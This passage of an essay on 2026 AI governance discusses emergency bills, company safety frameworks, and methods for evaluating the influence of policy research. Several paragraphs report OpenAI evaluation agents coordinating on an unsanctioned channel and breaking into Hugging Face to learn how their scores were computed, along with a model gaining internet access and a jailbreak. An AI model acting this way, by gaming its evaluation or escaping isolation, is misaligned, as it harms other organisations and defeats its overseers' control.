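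The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was drafted before the intrusion became public. The draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* reports that Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. Someone could have told the sponsors privately before then, but the bill's wording makes this unlikely. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during a test. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a structured test once the models reached another company's systems, but anyone who drafted the bill with the break-in in mind would presumably have settled the point.

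The bill's main ideas are older still. In September 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a range of responses for when a model proves dangerous after release. The bill contains similar measures.

| Purpose | 2023 paper | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop particular users | Block users or groups | Suspend an account, user or pattern of use |
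| Slow the model down | Limit its outputs per hour | Throttle its speed or users' access |
| Limit what it can do | Filter outputs or restrict features | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Keep services running | Agree fallback options with customers | Switch to a backup or earlier version |
| Stop it completely | Withdraw or destroy the model | Shut the model down |

The bill also calls its approach a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". This unusual term suggests that someone involved knew the paper or later work that repeated the term, such as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). This is an inference from the wording, since nobody has said publicly where the drafters got it. The bill's approach also differs considerably from the paper's. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare these measures and decide when to use them, while the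 bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act.

The June directive is more likely than the break-in to have influenced the text, since it came a month before the draft. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Lieu argues in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that they shouldn't have to invent a procedure during an emergency. In June, Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

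Yet the bill might not have helped in either case. The secretary could give an emergency order only after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Amazon found its jailbreak through testing, and nobody has shown that it led to an attack. The definition also excludes tests, so it may not cover the break-in either.

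### Promises that companies made in advance

Many urgent decisions about AI never reach a government, because the company that built the model has to act first. By 2026, leading companies had published safety frameworks meant to settle some of these decisions beforehand. The idea of an if-then commitment came partly from outside the companies. In 2023, ARC Evals, a non-profit testing group now called METR, urged companies to say which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and to stop if they could not provide those safeguards. Anthropic published such a policy that September and thanked ARC Evals for its help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

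ARC Evals' proposal is one of the clearest cases of AI governance research entering company policy, because the proposal, its adoption and its acknowledgement are all public. It is less clear what the companies would have done without it. Anthropic's staff were already worried about the same dangers and might have written a similar policy anyway.

Companies have since loosened some of these promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Time magazine reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that cautious companies could lose ground to careless ones, so the worry is reasonable,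 but advance promises are supposed to hold even under competitive pressure.

After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed new rules that would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic promises to start putting defences in place against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A scale like this would have given officials a better basis for acting than a phone call. However, Anthropic designed it just after arguing that Fable 5's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and that jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the final version, but an independent body would be better placed to test whether the scores predict real harm.

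### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In April, before any government order, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It first gave the model to 12 US technology and financial firms so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It then added about 40 US software companies, in consultation with security agencies. By June, about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026).

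Researchers had been writing about releasing models in stages since at least 2019. The new evidence was the model's performance in Anthropic's own tests. Outsiders could check some of this evidence. Stamos, who accuses Anthropic of exaggerating, still thinks Mythos is probably the best model for finding software flaws and is particularly good at writing working attacks. But he thinks the decisive change came a year earlier, when ordinary models became better than people at finding flaws.

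The restriction gave defenders extra time, though perhaps not much. By late May, OpenAI had a model that was almost as capable, according to its own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest a few weeks might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to repair their software. A similar delay would help much less against biological weapons, since vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software update.

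Anthropic may also have limited access to Mythos because it was short of computing power. Officials cited such a shortage when the White House reportedly resisted giving Mythos to more firms, and it would have made a public release difficult too. Only people inside the company can say how much the shortage affected the decision.

### OpenAI's break-in and pause

OpenAI had loosened its models' usual restrictions for the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It said the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning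 how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than stealing the answers.

This changes what a company should do to prevent another attack, because hiding the answers more securely would not be enough if the agents were mainly focused on the scoring. METR's work came too late to help stop the break-in, but it gave OpenAI and legislators a better account of what had happened. Lieu was still writing in mid-August, however, that the model had simply gone to find the answer key.

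On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before the public can. The company must now make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

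Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI researchers had been recommending them for several years. OpenAI could therefore adopt an idea that others had already developed, much as the drafters of the AI Kill Switch Act did. It is unclear who proposed the pause, what evidence they had on the day, or whether METR's findings influenced the new rules.

Outsiders can check some company claims much better than others.

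| Company's claim | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking | Partner firms used it, and British government tests allowed a comparison with OpenAI's model |
| Anthropic: weaker models could match what Amazon got from Fable 5 | Moussouris read Amazon's report, and anyone else who had it could repeat the test |
| Anthropic: the new classifier stops Amazon's technique over 99% of the time | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the public has its verdict only from Anthropic |
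| OpenAI: the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers | METR investigated and reached a different view of their main motive |
| OpenAI: it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds | A tester would need access to OpenAI's internal systems |

### Advice from inside and outside

OpenAI's pause supports Dafoe's view that an adviser can do more from inside a company, at least when speed matters. When a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, an employee can see the records and speak to the person in charge within minutes, while an outside researcher may not hear about it for weeks.

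But employees depend on the company for their jobs, and the public usually cannot see what they advised, so a chief executive may ignore a warning without anyone outside the company knowing. By contrast, METR could publish a view of the break-in that differed from OpenAI's, and CAISI and the NSA could reject Anthropic's first changes. An employee would have found it harder to reject those changes while the company's models were offline and its business was suffering.

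Outsiders are most useful in an emergency if they already have access. CAISI could test Anthropic's new safeguards within two weeks partly because it had worked with the company before. Amazon found the jailbreak within days of the launch. Moussouris, by contrast, could comment only after the government had acted, and only on a report that Anthropic had chosen to show her. Companies could give independent testers access before a crisis and let them publish what they find.

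The June directive may make companies less willing to share information with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might hold back after seeing how it treated Anthropic, which had been unusually open about the dangers of its own models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins give the example of a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. If no law requires its executives to tell the government, they may keep quiet for fear of losing the product, and officials would lose time they need to prepare.

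## How to judge whether a piece of research improved a decision

When a think tank tells its funders that its paper improved a government decision, it is claiming that the paper reached someone involved in the decision, that this person chose differently because of it, and that the new choice was better than the one it replaced. If other people were pushing for the same choice, the think tank is also claiming a particular share of the credit. An evaluator has to check these claims separately, because a paper can reach a minister without affecting her decision, or can lead her to make a worse one.

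Secrecy can make it hard to show that research even reached the decision-maker. US law generally keeps a president's records closed to public requests until five years after he leaves office. Sometimes the decision itself is secret. The June 2026 order told agencies to design a framework for testing frontier models, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. The government had still not released it in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher's advice on testing went into it.

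To judge whether research changed a decision, an evaluator has to estimate what the decision-makers would have chosen without it. This is difficult because a decision often has several causes and happens only once. It can also take a long time to learn whether the new choice was better, since a rule against a rare disaster, for example, may look pointless for years.

Credit is hard to divide even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a minister will adopt a safety rule only if one institute drafts it and another wins over the finance ministry. Each institute can truthfully say that there would be no rule without it, so their claims add up to 200% of the credit. If either institute could have secured the rule alone, removing one would change nothing, and by the same test their claims add up to zero. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages the difference each institute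 makes over every order in which they could have joined the effort, and gives each half the credit in both situations. That is a fair way to share praise, but a funder deciding whether to renew one institute's grant needs to know what would be lost without that institute. That loss is the whole rule if the minister needed both institutes, and nothing if either would have been enough.

### Following an idea into a policy

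Process tracing is designed for questions about a single case. The evaluator lists the steps by which the research could have changed the decision, then looks for the traces each step should have left. A trace is strong evidence that the research mattered if it would be likely in that case and unlikely otherwise.

Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, describe using process tracing to assess whether a World Bank report had influenced economic reforms in an unnamed middle-income country. The evaluators first built a timeline from speeches, parliamentary decisions, press coverage and internal documents. They then identified three obstacles to reform: policymakers had not recognised the problem, did not know how to solve it and had no agreed policy. For each obstacle, the evaluators wrote down who might have done what to remove it, and why others would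 have responded. For instance, Bank staff might have discussed drafts with national officials so that the officials would see the ideas as their own.

Finding no overlap between the reforms and the Bank's ideas would have counted heavily against the claim that the Bank influenced them. But overlap alone would prove little, because a think tank in the country had reached similar conclusions. Finding distinctive wording from the Bank's report in the reforms would be much better evidence, as long as nobody else had used that wording first.

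At first, some evidence suggested that the think tank had influenced the reforms more than the Bank had. But when the evaluators compared successive drafts, they found that many ideas in early drafts of the Bank's report were missing from the think tank's early papers and appeared in its work only later. They also found a speech in which the head of state cited the Bank as a reason for changing direction. They concluded that the Bank had "very probably" influenced the reforms in the way they had theorised.

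This conclusion may be somewhat generous. The evaluators could not interview the national officials, and the think tank sent only a brief written statement. A head of state might also cite the World Bank to justify reforms he already wanted. Raimondo works for the Bank's own evaluation group, and the evaluators chose this case partly because it looked like a success.

Process tracing often takes several rounds of interviews and document searches, so evaluators can examine only a few important episodes. They can reach the wrong conclusion by overlooking a rival explanation, or by treating two colleagues' matching accounts as independent when the colleagues have discussed the events with each other.

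Contribution analysis is usually cheaper. The evaluator describes how the work was supposed to lead to the result, gathers evidence on each step and on other influences, and judges whether the work plausibly contributed. But the evaluator may accept a plausible story without asking whether the same evidence would exist if the story were false. To guard against this, Befani and Mayne combine contribution analysis with process tracing in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*. Their procedure can raise or lower confidence that a project had an effect, but it does not measure how large the effect was.

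The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) used process tracing to examine a conservation network's claim that it had helped change Uganda's policy on gorilla tourism. The Uganda Wildlife Authority had raised local communities' share of each tourist permit fee from $5 to $10. The network's research had linked illegal activity in the park to anger over how the authority shared its revenue, according to IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017). But communities were also pressing for more money, and one member of the network also belonged to the authority. The evaluators could not speak to some people who might have given stronger evidence, so they had only limited confidence in parts of the claim. An internal team did the evaluation, according to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*. Insiders have a reason to exaggerate, so the team's caution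 makes the result more credible.

### Did "kick the tires" shape the June order?

The same method can test a claim about AI policy. On 5 May 2026, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that companies voluntarily let CAISI test powerful new models two or three weeks before release. Under the proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could pay to help local governments, businesses and others protect themselves if the tests revealed a serious threat. Four weeks after the proposal, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review. The claim to test is that this review would have been noticeably different without the proposal.

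The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true. Most proposals change nothing, but Ball had worked on AI policy in the White House science office (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), so he may have known some of the people involved. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* treats such probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief given limited information.

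The proposal and the order have similar wording and ideas. Both describe a voluntary period before release, and both give CISA a role in helping local bodies defend themselves. The evaluator thinks there would be a 0.9 probability of finding this much similarity if the proposal had shaped the order, and a 0.5 probability if it had not. The chance that the claim is true rises to 31%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

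The increase is modest because the drafters could have got these ideas elsewhere. Ball and Frazier begin by citing a New York Times report that the White House was already considering a review. Tom's Hardware reports in *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* that White House staff had by then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026) report in *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* that by 21 May officials had worked on the order for about a month, with input from AI companies. CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with developers. Anyone who thought the president lacked the power to make testing compulsory would probably have chosen a voluntary scheme.

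Frazier later wrote, in his article with Rozenshtein, that the draft order was similar to his proposal. His remark adds almost no evidence that the proposal influenced the order, because he was comparing the same two texts and would probably have noticed the resemblance whether or not the drafters had read his work.

A note by one of the drafters that named the proposal would be much stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that such a note exists if the proposal shaped the order, since officials often don't record their sources, and only a 0.02 probability if it didn't. Finding the note would raise the chance to 87%:

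(0.31 × 0.3) / (0.31 × 0.3 + 0.69 × 0.02) ≈ 0.87

If the evaluator searched all the drafters' papers and found no note, the chance would fall to 24%:

(0.31 × 0.7) / (0.31 × 0.7 + 0.69 × 0.98) ≈ 0.24

Finding nothing lowers the chance this much only if the search is complete. If the evaluator could see only a tenth of the papers, finding nothing would lower it by less than one percentage point.

The starting figure also matters. The table shows how the result would change for evaluators who began with different views.

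| Starting chance | After the similar wording | If a note turns up | If a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 59% | 6% |
| 20% | 31% | 87% | 24% |
| 50% | 64% | 96% | 56% |

A fuller calculation would include the differences between the texts, which count somewhat against the claim. Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to run the tests and to use publicly disclosed evaluations, but the White House order relies on classified tests led by the NSA and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The review period shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30, which is closer to what Ball and Frazier wanted, but Axios credits Sacks with that change.

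Beach and Raimondo advise evaluators to leave such numbers out of their final reports unless they can estimate the probabilities meaningfully. Nobody can do that here, so the public conclusion would be "probably not, on present evidence". The evaluator can still use the numbers during the work to see that looking for a note is far more useful than comparing the texts again. Ball could also have advised the drafters by phone. The influence would then have come from a trusted adviser, and the article might have made no difference.

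### Asking people who know the field

Interviews with well-placed observers can reveal such calls. These are people who saw the decision up close and have little to gain from the answer, such as a civil servant who has since retired. The evaluator interviews them separately and asks what changed the minister's mind before mentioning any research, so that the question doesn't suggest the answer. Interviewing them and checking their accounts against records might take a week or two for one decision. The method fails if the observers did not know what the minister was thinking, or if they are all repeating a story they heard from the same researcher.

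Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who once directed policy and research at a large foundation, think this kind of judgement is unavoidable. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare two long, well-funded American campaigns. The campaign for health care reform succeeded in 2010, while the campaign to limit carbon emissions produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor. They suggest the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, a funder could learn little from the health campaign's success about whether its methods are worth copying.

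Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to back a wide range of organisations and judge the results of all their grants together over many years. They also want funders to evaluate organisations more than individual projects, asking whether an organisation adapts well and whether others in its field trust it. Rivalry or friendship may bias these opinions, so the evaluator has to know the field well enough to allow for this.

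Their advice suits AI governance in some ways, since years can pass before a paper has a chance to influence policy. But averaging over many grants removes only luck, so if every organisation exaggerates its influence, the average will be exaggerated too. It is also hard for others to check a grant officer's judgement, and the officer may think most highly of people who share her views. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes supporting expert judgement by scoring each campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions. The scores make it easier to see where two experts disagree, but they are better suited to choosing future grants than to showing whether past ones made a difference.

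Britain uses written case studies on a much larger scale. In the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that affects universities' funding, each university submits case studies on how its research has benefited the world outside academia. These counted for a quarter of the overall result in 2021. Each case study describes the research, the change that followed and the evidence connecting them, which may include policy documents or letters from officials. Panels of academics and research users score it for reach and significance.

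These case studies take a great deal of staff time to prepare. Universities choose which ones to submit, and they have no reason to pick research that influenced no one or made a policy worse. An official who writes a supporting letter has little reason to mention others who gave the same advice. The case studies can help evaluators find decisions worth investigating, but they cannot show how often research improves decisions.

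### Delivering briefings in a random order

Randomised experiments are better than any of these methods at estimating what would have happened without help, but some organisations will not agree to go without it. Evaluators can instead help every organisation, randomise when each one gets the help, and use those still waiting as a comparison group.

Williamson, Barker and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, did this with six health policy agencies in Sydney. They randomly assigned two agencies to each of three start dates, six months apart. Each agency then had a year of staff training, leadership sessions, meetings with researchers and help setting up systems for using research. The evaluators took measurements at every agency every six months for 30 months.

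Staff became more confident in their research skills, and agency leaders reported better systems for using research. Eighteen of 20 measures changed in the direction the researchers had hoped for, though many of the changes were not statistically significant. Most of this evidence came from people describing themselves or their own agencies. Williamson and colleagues had also developed a way to assess research use in policy documents, but an agency can take over a year to write one, so the trial was too short for this measure to be dependable. The trial is reasonable evidence that training can change how agencies work, but weak evidence that their policies improved.

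Staggering could work for AI briefings when researchers have too few staff to brief everyone at once. If they can brief ten of 60 legislative offices each week, they could choose the order at random and compare the offices already briefed with those still waiting, at almost no extra cost. The comparison would underestimate the effect if legislators passed the information on, as those in Zelizer's study did. Staggering is unsuitable for urgent warnings, since nobody should delay telling a hospital about an attack for the sake of an experiment.

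### Judging a decision without hindsight

People tend to think worse of a decision once they know it turned out badly, even if the decision-maker could not have foreseen the outcome. To avoid this, an evaluator can withhold the outcome from reviewers and ask them to score the decision from the information available at the time.

The reviewers need a record made before the outcome was known, such as a decision log, which is a short, dated note that an official writes when she decides. The table shows what the regulator from the earlier example might write if her options were to leave a model alone, restrict it or require a staged release.

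| Entry | What the regulator writes |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Leave the model alone, staged release, full restriction |
| Choice | Leave the model alone |
| Forecast | 20% chance of serious harm if she does |
| Key facts checked | She has seen the test results, but the company has not sent its incident file |
| Reversibility | She can restrict the model later, but cannot undo harm that has already happened |
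| What would change the choice | A chance of harm above about 21%, when a staged release becomes better |

A reviewer would notice that her forecast is very close to the point where she should change her mind, and that she decided without the incident file. How much the missing file counts against her depends on how soon the company could have sent it.

She can also use the log to check whether a piece of research influenced her, by recording her forecast and preferred option before and after reading the research. A change between the two entries is better evidence than her memory a year later, though something else that happened in between may have caused it.

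A long series of forecasts can help show how accurate a forecaster is, but one bad outcome cannot show that a 20% forecast was wrong. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the regulator gives ten models a 20% chance of causing harm and two of them do, she scores 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is worse. Serious AI emergencies are too rare to produce many scores, so officials could also forecast smaller events, such as whether a company will fix a flaw by Friday.

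A log takes only a few minutes to write, but officials may write it with a future inquiry in mind and leave out their real reasons. Politicians may refuse to keep one. Reviewers can also disagree about what an official should have known, though the log gives them a specific record to discuss.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

Researchers can keep a similar record of their own work. Before publishing, they could write down which decision they hope to affect, who will make it and when, what they expect to happen without their work, and what would count as failure. They could then date the note and give it to someone outside their organisation.

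If Ball and Frazier had done this on 5 May, they might have predicted that the government would adopt a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks, run by CAISI, and specified that it would count as a failure if another agency took the lead. By that standard, the June order was at best a partial success. Without such a note, anyone looking back can easily forget the differences and count only the similarities.

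A note also stops researchers from reporting only their successes. Someone who makes many proposals will probably see one of them resemble a later policy by chance. Around the same time, Ball co-wrote a New York Times article calling on Congress to require outside audits of AI companies' safety claims, Tom's Hardware reports. The June order does not require any.

Teles and Schmitt warn that fixed plans can mislead funders, because good advocates change course when politics changes. Researchers could record such changes as dated amendments to the note. An institute that drops a proposal after an election and explains why at the time is adapting, but readers should be more sceptical if it announces a new goal only after reaching it.

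### Trained people and trusted advisers

The effects of training people are harder to record in advance, because nobody knows which decisions they will face. The Centre for the Governance of AI tracks where people go after its programmes, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute among their destinations. People at these institutions make or influence important decisions, so the destinations are a useful early sign. But talented applicants might have got there anyway, and someone who gets a job in the Senate may have taken it from an equally good candidate.

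If a programme has too many good applicants, its organisers could compare the people they accept with similar people they turn away. Suppose 40 applicants seem equally promising and there are 20 places, so the organisers draw lots. Five years later, 12 of the 20 participants work in government, and so do 8 of the 20 people who were turned away. The best estimate is that the programme put four people into government, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. To be more certain, the organisers would need to combine several years of results and keep in touch with the people they rejected. They would still not know whether the extra four people improved government decisions.

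To judge the effect of advisers, an evaluator could ask officials soon after each emergency whom they called, what they learnt and what they would have done without the advice. Advisers could also keep dated records of their advice, including advice that officials ignored or that proved wrong. Over several years, the interviews and records would show whether officials turn to the advisers who are most often right or only to the ones they know best. Without such evidence, nobody can test Dafoe's estimate that most of the value of research lies outside the written product.

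Organisations that train people well may look less successful than they are. Teles and Schmitt point out that some organisations regularly lose young staff to more prominent employers, which can be a sign of success. A funder who counted only an organisation's own papers would miss this.

### What organisations report about themselves

AI governance organisations publish many figures that are easier to collect than evidence of better decisions. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, highlights more than 30 publications, growth from 20 to 28 staff, and 6,089 applications for its seasonal fellowship, up from 638 a year earlier. Participants in its summer fellowship on EU law gave an average score of 9.6 for how likely they were to recommend it. These figures are good evidence that LawAI is productive and that people want to work with it, but not that any official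 made a better decision.

ControlAI campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *2025 Impact report* says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and that its work "led to" hearings in the Canadian Parliament. An evaluator could test the claim about hearings by asking the committee's staff when they first considered holding them, who suggested the subject and whether other groups had also asked for them. Even if the claim is true, a hearing is only a step towards a decision.

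Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* credits the institute, an Australian research organisation, with shaping 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. "Shaping" a guide could mean writing most of it or commenting on a draft. Another adviser might also have suggested the same changes.

None of these headline figures compares what happened with what would have happened without the organisation. Funders also can't easily use them to compare organisations, because each organisation counts something different. On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream* (2026) warns more generally that ideas of what counts as impact do not transfer well from one context to another.

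Funders who reward the most impressive numbers encourage organisations to inflate them. Teles and Schmitt prefer the practice of many conservative American foundations, whose staff spent much of their time reading their grantees' work instead of asking for measurements. An expert reader can tell whether a paper is good, but not whether it affected a decision. A funder could learn more by choosing a few grants at random each year and paying an outsider to trace their effects. Random selection would stop the funder and the organisations from choosing only the cases that look most successful.

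### Networks of experts, and influence that does harm

An outsider is especially important because critics accuse some funders and researchers of forming a closed network. The Stanford Review, a student publication, alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, planned a campaign to slow AI development. It says they exploited the Hugging Face break-in, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. It traces links from the movement to the groups that supported the letter and to METR, which investigated the break-in. It also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with the researcher 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online.

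These links show that many of the people involved knew one another and shared some funders, but they are weak evidence of a plot. Newspapers often arrange interviews before an announcement, and people who worry about the same danger tend to work for the same few organisations. The Stanford Review also presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a direct response to the break-in, although the draft was written before the break-in became public. METR's funding does not make its findings about the break-in wrong.

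A more modest version of the criticism is harder to answer. If a few donors pay for the research, the training and the advisers, officials may hear a narrower range of ideas, even if nobody intends it. This is also a risk with research that AI companies fund. Repeated findings can also mislead officials, as they can in public comments. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then reads five reports concluding that it is. Each report is twice as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The official's estimate should rise to 89% if the reports are independent, but only to 33% if they all rely on the same study.

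Defenders of these networks can reply that someone has to pay for the research and that critics can check the published work. They can also point to rich and well-connected opponents. Freifeld and colleagues report that technology executives are among the president's largest donors, and describe the Abundance Institute, where Frazier is a senior fellow, as often aligned with the industry. Support for government testing also extends well beyond effective altruism. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that, before the June order, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of Trump's movement urged him to make testing compulsory.

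This is a good reply to the claim that one network controls AI policy, but it does not show that the network's influence is beneficial. An evaluator could check whether its researchers have published findings their funders disliked, and whether they changed their advice when the evidence changed. Organisations could help by disclosing their funding and including a reviewer their critics trust.

Any such evaluation has to allow for harm. Suppose a funder's grants changed four decisions. Three of the changes prevented a loss of 10 units each, but the fourth led a government to drop a useful safeguard, which caused a loss of 50. An evaluator who counted only influence would report four successes, although the grants did 20 units more harm than good. Funders could commit in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is. They could also have the evaluator interview people who opposed the decisions,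 since they are often the most willing to explain what went wrong.
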